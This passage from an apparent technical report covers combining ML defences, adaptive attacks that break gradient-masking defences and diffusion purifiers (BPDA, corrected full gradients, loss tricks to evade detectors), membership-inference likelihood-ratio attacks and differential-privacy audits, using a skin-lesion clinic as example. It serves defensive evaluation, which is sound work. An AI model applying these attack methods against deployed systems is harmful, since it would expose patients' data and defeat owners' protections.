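The second cause resembles ordinary forgetting. A network fine-tuned for one purpose can lose what it learned for another, because both depend on the same weights. For example, if a model is trained first for robustness and then separately for fairness, the fairness training could undo much of the robustness.

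### Predicting conflicts with Def\Con

Testing every combination is expensive, so Duddu and colleagues turned the two causes into a procedure called Def\Con. It takes two defences in the order in which the owner would apply them:

1. Do both act at the same stage, which can be before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the second defence change the whole model or all the data? If so, predict a conflict, because it may overwrite the first. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, predict that the two are compatible.
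3. Does the first defence rely on a weakness, as a backdoor watermark does? If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Does the second defence remove that weakness, even as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict, otherwise compatibility.

For three or more defences, the owner checks the pairs and looks for an order without conflicts.

The researchers scored the predictions by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that the procedure identifies correctly. On eight pairs with known results, Def\Con identified four of the five compatible pairs and all three conflicts, which gives 90%. A simple rule that treats two defences as compatible whenever they act at different stages scored 40%, because it missed every conflict.

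On 30 new pairs, Def\Con correctly classified all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts, for a score of 81%. The team then tried other settings for the three pairs Def\Con had got wrong. One of them no longer conflicted, which raised the score to 86%, compared with 36% for the simple rule.

These scores are less impressive than they look. The team had used earlier results to design the procedure, so the 90% is not an independent test. The rise to 86% came from changing the defences until they matched the prediction. The simple rule is also a poor baseline, since calling every pair compatible would score 50%. All five conflicts that Def\Con found among the new pairs involved a watermark followed by a remedy against backdoors, which an expert would have predicted anyway.

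Def\Con wrongly predicted that an owner could train a model adversarially and then prune it to remove a backdoor. Pruning cut robust accuracy from 76.6% to 46.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.4% to zero on UTKFace, a set of face photographs. Other settings didn't help. The team suspects that some of the weights that stored the backdoor also supported the robustness. This is a case of overwriting, which Def\Con checks for only when both defences act at the same stage.

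Adversarial training and DP-SGD both act during training and change the whole model, so Def\Con predicts that they conflict. The Def\Con experiments excluded this pair and nine others like it, because combining them means modifying at least one defence or running them in turn. DP-Adv is a modification that does both in one loop, so neither overwrites the other, but accuracy is lower.

### Seven hundred combinations

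Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (May 2026), in *Landseer*, used the slower method of running the combinations. Their framework packages each defence so that it can pass its output to the next. They surveyed 35 published defences, of which 11 had no public code, four worked only on tables of data and six would not run. The team integrated 11 of the remaining 14 and tested over 700 combinations of them on CIFAR-10, flagging a combination whenever a measure of accuracy or protection changed by more than 2%.

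The team could compare its results with earlier work for 15 pairs. Its results agreed with at least one earlier study on 13 of them, including adversarial training followed by backdoor removal, the pair that Def\Con had predicted incorrectly. They contradicted earlier work on three. For example, Def\Con predicts that adversarial training doesn't interfere with fingerprinting, which identifies a copied model by its existing behaviour rather than by an added watermark. Sharma and colleagues found that it did, as one earlier study had. They suggest that such results may depend on which version of each defence the tester chooses.

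They also report a conflict between robustness and privacy, but this is weak evidence about DP-Adv, which applies both defences during training. The pairs they compared apply one defence during training and the other afterwards. Their private models also kept batch normalisation, which undermines clipping, so DP-SGD's guarantee probably did not hold.

The most useful finding is that how well remedies combine depends on their order and the stage at which each is applied. Filtering outliers before adversarial training improved both protections, but removing a backdoor after adversarial training caused a conflict. When a later step also trained or cleaned the model, filtering the data before adding a watermark generally worked better than filtering it afterwards, probably because a filter treats watermarked images as poison and removes some of them.

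Defences that acted before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. The threshold for counting interference was low, and some of the flagged changes were improvements. Still, the figure is a reason to prefer remedies that act after training, or outside the model, whenever they are good enough.

These results all come from ResNet-20, a very small network, on one dataset of thumbnail pictures. The team kept each defence's original training settings, so some conflicts may come from mismatched settings rather than the defences themselves. Def\Con's experiments used two datasets and equally small networks. Sharma and colleagues also assume that combining defences creates no new kinds of attack. That assumption can fail when, for example, publishing a certificate's radius reveals the confidence score that an owner has hidden for privacy.

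### Decisions for the clinic

The clinic should address membership inference first, because an attacker needs only the website to attempt it. The first measures are to require a login, limit daily uploads and omit confidence scores from answers. These don't change the data or the weights, so they can't undo a later remedy, and the clinic can introduce them while it prepares a new model.

The clinic should clean its training data next, since doing so later would mean retraining. It should trace where its 50,000 photographs came from and drop any source it can't trust. If it uses automatic filters, it should check what they remove for each skin tone. Duddu and colleagues cite evidence that filters can mistake records from minority groups for outliers, and private training and adversarial training can already disadvantage these groups.

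The other reason is privacy. Duddu and colleagues write that changing the data before private training uses none of the privacy budget. That is true of a rule applied to each patient's photographs separately, such as rejecting files from a certain supplier. But if a filter compares patients with one another, adding one patient can change which others it removes, and DP-SGD's privacy calculation doesn't cover that influence. The clinic should use rules that apply to each patient separately, or a filter built entirely from public images.

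The clinic can then use DP-SGD to train a new classifier from public weights, with patient-level privacy at an ε of about 3, and take the old one offline. On EyePACS, training at ε = 3 lowered AUC by about four points, but the privacy guarantee covered only single images, so the clinic's model could lose more.

The hardest choice is whether to add adversarial training. The clinic should first measure how robust the private model already is, since published results on the robustness of private models conflict. If it is as fragile as the old model, the closest published result for combined training is the one on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, where accuracy fell heavily. A larger network with public pretraining would probably do better, but how much better on skin photographs is unknown.

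The case for accepting that drawback is weak while the weights stay on the clinic's own server. In the test that cut accuracy to 3%, the attacker was assumed to have a full copy of the model. The more likely tricks, felt-pen marks and bad lighting, change a photograph by more than any small r allows. Training on photographs with such marks and lighting suits these tricks better, provided the trainer averages the gradients of all a patient's photographs, including the altered copies, before clipping. A dermatologist can review uncertain cases.

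The answer changes if the clinic puts the classifier into a phone app, because anyone could then extract the weights. A sensible plan would be to start from public, adversarially trained weights and then fine-tune them with DP-Adv at a small r. Starting from public weights uses none of the patients' privacy budget. If the fine-tuned classifier misses too many dangerous moles, it should stay on the server.

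The clinic might also want a watermark in case a rival copies its model. A backdoor watermark is a poor choice because DP-SGD tends to suppress it. Duddu and colleagues found another kind compatible with DP-SGD. It deliberately changes a small share of the model's answers, 0.2% in their tests, so that a copy learns the same errors. At 1,000 uploads a day, that would give two patients a day a false answer about their skin, so the clinic should do without a watermark and rely on its upload limit.

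Finally, the clinic should avoid altering the finished model piecemeal. If someone later finds a backdoor, pruning is the quick remedy, but it could remove any robustness the model has, as it did on UTKFace. Retraining from clean data is slower but safer. After either remedy, the clinic has to repeat both of its original tests.

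## Testing whether the repair holds

Repeating the clinic's two original tests is necessary but not enough, because a repair may work only against the attack used in the test. An evasion attack can fail for technical reasons while the weakness remains, and an average privacy score can look good even when a few people are badly exposed.

### Gradient masking and its warning signs

PGD needs a useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of eight levels before the image reaches the classifier. Almost any tiny change disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero, as it was for the MNIST network that ignored faint pixels. But if a pixel is near a rounding threshold, an attacker can push it across, and a change of 8/255 can become one of 36/255. The defence therefore makes the model weaker, even though it appears highly robust in a PGD test.

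Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker get around a defense that rounds an image's pixel values. The attack runs the real rounding step to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradients as if rounding left the image unchanged.

Some test results should make an owner suspect masking. A one-step attack that lowers accuracy more than a many-step attack suggests the gradient near the image is misleading. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, since an attacker with the weights can always ignore them. An attack with no limit on r should succeed on every image. At r = 128/255 the attacker can already turn any image a uniform grey, so accuracy well above guessing means the attack is failing.

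*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applied checks of this kind to two defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. At 128/255, accuracy on ten pages fell only to 30% and 35%, which is hard to interpret with so few pages. In a second check, running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one defence and 15 points for the other, so the shorter attack had overstated the second defence's robustness. A model that shows no warning signs may still not be robust.

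### How adaptive testing became the standard

Some remedies try to detect adversarial examples and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they tested by using new loss functions. If a detector gives each input a suspicion score, for example, the attacker can subtract a multiple of that score from the loss that PGD maximizes. PGD then searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. They concluded that the properties the detectors relied on were not intrinsic to adversarial examples.

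Detection can still help against attackers who don't prepare for it, as it did with the altered phishing pages that reached human analysts.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the threat models stated in the defences' own papers.

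Researchers then began to test their defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and co-workers broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried such attacks. The label "adaptive" is therefore weak evidence that a defence was tested well, and a reader should check what the attack did.

A good adaptive attack targets the part of the defence that stops ordinary attacks. The tester writes a loss that matches the system's final decision and computes gradients through every component, using approximations only where exact gradients don't exist. If the defence adds random noise, the tester averages the gradient over many draws of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. The tester then runs the attack longer to see whether accuracy keeps falling.

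### Purification with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the attacker's change before classification. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds noise to the incoming image to mask the change, then removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model. The owner doesn't have to retrain the classifier, and the method isn't specific to one norm. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture. In CIFAR-10 tests at L∞ r = 8/255, *ADBM* (2024) raised the number of noise steps from 100 to 150. Robust accuracy rose from 42.16% to 49.02%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 87.89%.

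Purifiers are hard to test because they run a large network many times for each image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that computing the full gradient often takes an impractical amount of memory, so early tests used approximations. One such approximation, BPDA, works well against simple filters such as JPEG compression, whose output is close to their input. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), it works much less well against diffusion purifiers because they noticeably change even clean images.

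A tester can save memory by storing only some intermediate results and recomputing the rest, but this takes time. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end processors for two days to attack a purifier successfully, even though it used a weaker version with only nine diffusion steps.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in all earlier implementations of the full gradient. In one of them, rounding made the time steps in the gradient calculation differ slightly from those in the purification. The table compares their corrected gradient with BPDA on 256 CIFAR-10 images at L∞ r = 8/255. GDMP is a purifier that uses the original image to guide noise removal.

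| Purifier | Gradient used by the attack | Correct on all ten purifications | Correct by majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| DiffPure | Corrected full gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73% | 53.52% |
| GDMP | Corrected full gradient | 7.03% | 16.8% |

The third column matters because the noise is random and an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If an image fools the system 20% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already warned in *DiffHammer* (2024) that testing a single purification underestimates this risk. A majority vote reduces the risk, but the owner has to purify every image several times.

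Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them by visual similarity instead of a norm. It reduced accuracy to about 3% for DiffPure, even with majority voting, and to 0.78% for an adversarially trained network. The attack doesn't have to stay within an L∞ limit of 8/255, so these results don't contradict claims of robustness to changes within that limit.

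The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, a purifier with a reported robust accuracy of 92.67%. The original test did not compute meaningful gradients because they required second derivatives, which the software disables by default. With correct gradients, Kassis and colleagues reduced accuracy to 2.73% when the classifier had to be right on all 128 purifications of an input, and to 25.78% when a majority vote decided the classification.

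Some newer defences block gradients on purpose. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) credits part of its white-box robustness to operations that stop gradients from reaching the attacker. This is gradient masking, and an attacker who has the code can replace those operations with equivalent ones that let gradients through.

The strongest recent claims come from purifiers that repeatedly adjust the image until it is natural according to the diffusion model. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports that its best such method kept 90.10% accuracy under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, while a version of DiffPure kept none. The test used only 64 images, and the method's designers ran it themselves. A simpler version of TARO scored 88.27% under an attack with approximate gradients but 71.09% under a different attack through the full purification process. The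 best version scored 87.50% under that second attack, on 128 images.

That would be far above the adversarial training record of 73.71%. It may be a real advance, but MimicDiffusion's score looked just as impressive before others tested it. An owner should wait until independent attacks have tested TARO before relying on it. Text purifiers need the same caution. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken the two main ones, but that may be because nobody has tried hard enough.

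### AutoAttack and minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack, the test behind RobustBench's scores, needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the ordinary loss is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a second loss uses ratios of differences between class scores. A very confident model can have slopes so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the ratio avoids this because multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.
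- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
- Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the model's scores, so it can succeed when gradients are masked.

Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 models and got lower robust accuracy in all but one case, often by more than ten points. But AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Talluri cites another attack that did better on 16 of 20 defences.

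AutoAttack is especially unreliable for purifiers. It has a version for randomised defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) cites cases where that version was weaker than the standard one. A good AutoAttack score should therefore be a minimum requirement before adaptive testing.

AutoAttack also tests only one r at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change to each image that fools the model, so one set of results gives robust accuracy at every r. For example, if the smallest changes found for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 (in units of 1/255), robust accuracy is 75% at r = 4/255 and 50% at r = 8/255.

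The team used 17 models to choose its combinations of attacks, then tested them on 13 others, with up to 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. At the usual L2 limits, the combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. On one ImageNet model, robust accuracy was 15.5% under the combination and 20.3% under AutoAttack. For L∞ attacks, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

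The curves also show how much a ranking can depend on r. When the team varied r in L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. Owners should therefore compare repairs across the whole range of changes an attacker might make.

The curves can also save computation. More attacks can only lower a curve, so if a test with only a few attacks already puts a new model's curve below the old one's everywhere, the owner can reject the new model without testing it further. But all the attacks in the collection use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that such attacks don't faithfully test defences that mask gradients. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, therefore remains useful alongside the new method.

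### The likelihood-ratio test for membership

Privacy tests can also be unreliable because the attack is too weak. The simple loss attack tends to confuse easy records with memorised ones, because the model is confident about both. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and co-workers, 2022) corrected this by estimating how the model would behave if trained with and without each record.

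The tester trains many substitute models on similar data, some with the record and some without it. For each model, the tester takes the probability p that the model assigns to the record's correct class and computes ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The results usually form two roughly bell-shaped distributions, one for models trained with the record and one for models trained without it. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "with" curve at the target model's value, divided by the height of the "without" curve at the same value.

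Suppose models trained with an unusual photograph of a tattooed arm typically assign the right class 95% confidence, models trained without it assign 40%, and the target model assigns 90%. With a standard deviation of 1 for both curves, the target's answer is about 22 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data. For a photograph of an ordinary mole, the figures might be 97% with the photograph, 96% without it and 97% for the target, and the ratio is only 1.05. The loss attack would rate the mole photograph as more likely to be in the training data, because the target model is more confident about it.

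The results should include the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. Half of the photographs in the clinic's test were members, but most of an employer's job applicants won't be patients. If 10 of 1,000 applicants are patients, an attack that is right 68% of the time on both groups would flag about 7 patients and 317 others, so the employer would learn little about any one of them. A much more dangerous attack, which identifies 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would flag 2 patients and about 1 other person.

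### When 51% accuracy hides a serious leak

Suppose the clinic retrains its classifier, and an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members is now right only 51% of the time. The attack may do very slightly better than chance on everyone. Or 2% of the photographs may be so unusual that the attack always gets them right, while it guesses on the rest. It would then be right on all 40 unusual photographs and half of the other 1,960, which is 1,020 out of 2,000, or 51%.

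In the second case, an attacker could identify about 1,000 of the clinic's 50,000 patients with almost complete certainty. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would find at least 2% of members, compared with roughly 0.1% if the small advantage were spread evenly. The clinic can't tell these cases apart by the average alone, so it also needs results for its most exposed records.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) retested five defences that had no privacy proof, using stronger attacks and measuring the leakage of the most vulnerable records. They found that earlier tests had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. None of the five protected privacy as well as a well-tuned DP-SGD model of similar accuracy, even though that model's ε was too large to give a meaningful formal guarantee.

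This supports using DP-SGD even when an owner can't use a small ε. It also suggests a practical test, in which the tester adds artificial records to a test copy of the training data. These records, known as canaries, are ones a model is likely to memorise, such as photographs with deliberately wrong labels. They stand in for the most exposed patients without revealing anything about a real patient.

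### Auditing a claimed ε

An audit uses a membership attack to check whether a training program meets its claimed ε. The limit that differential privacy sets on true-positive rates can be rearranged as

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right)$$

Suppose the tester trains 500 small models with a canary and 500 without it. The attack classifies the canary as a member for 100 models in the first group (20%) and 5 in the second (1%). Ignoring δ, the ratio of these rates suggests an ε of at least ln 20, or 3.0. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence lowers that minimum to about 2. A claim of ε = 1 would then almost certainly be false, while a claim of ε = 3 would be consistent with the audit but unproven.

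An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, because a better attack might reveal more leakage. The number of models also limits this bound, so even a perfect attack on these 1,000 could not establish an ε above about 4.9 with the same confidence. The upper bound still has to come from the proof and the privacy accountant.

Audits are most useful for finding coding mistakes. In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and co-workers used one to show that a published implementation did not meet its stated guarantee. An audit can require training hundreds of models, which often takes too much compute. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) presents a method that needs only one. The method randomly includes or leaves out each of many canary examples, then measures how well an attacker can guess which ones the model trained on.

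### A test procedure

An owner can combine these methods as follows:

1. Repeat the failed test with the same attack, r and access, on data that played no part in the repair. The clinic needs photographs that it used neither for training nor for choosing settings, plus known members for the privacy test.
2. Run an adaptive test. For evasion, start with AutoAttack, look for signs of gradient masking and then attack the specific defence. For privacy, use the likelihood-ratio test on the most exposed records and audit the training program with canaries.
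3. Test outside the stated threat model. Try other norms, larger changes and the cheap tricks that real attackers use, such as felt-pen marks and bad lighting in the clinic's case.
4. Recheck the other risks. Measure clean accuracy for each class and group, test membership inference after adversarial training, and test evasion after private training, which can also mask gradients.
5. Write down the claim with its norm, r, protected unit, ε, δ and date, and list the attacks tried. Repeat the tests after any change to the model or when a better attack appears.

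A clinic that chose private training without adversarial training might write this record, with figures invented here: "We tested the model on 7 October 2026. Clean accuracy is 86%. Training satisfied differential privacy with ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for adding or removing all of one patient's photographs. The guarantee doesn't cover the public starting weights. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio test identified 0.3% of canaries. Accuracy under AutoAttack in L∞ at r = 8/255 is 5%, so the weights must stay on the clinic's server."
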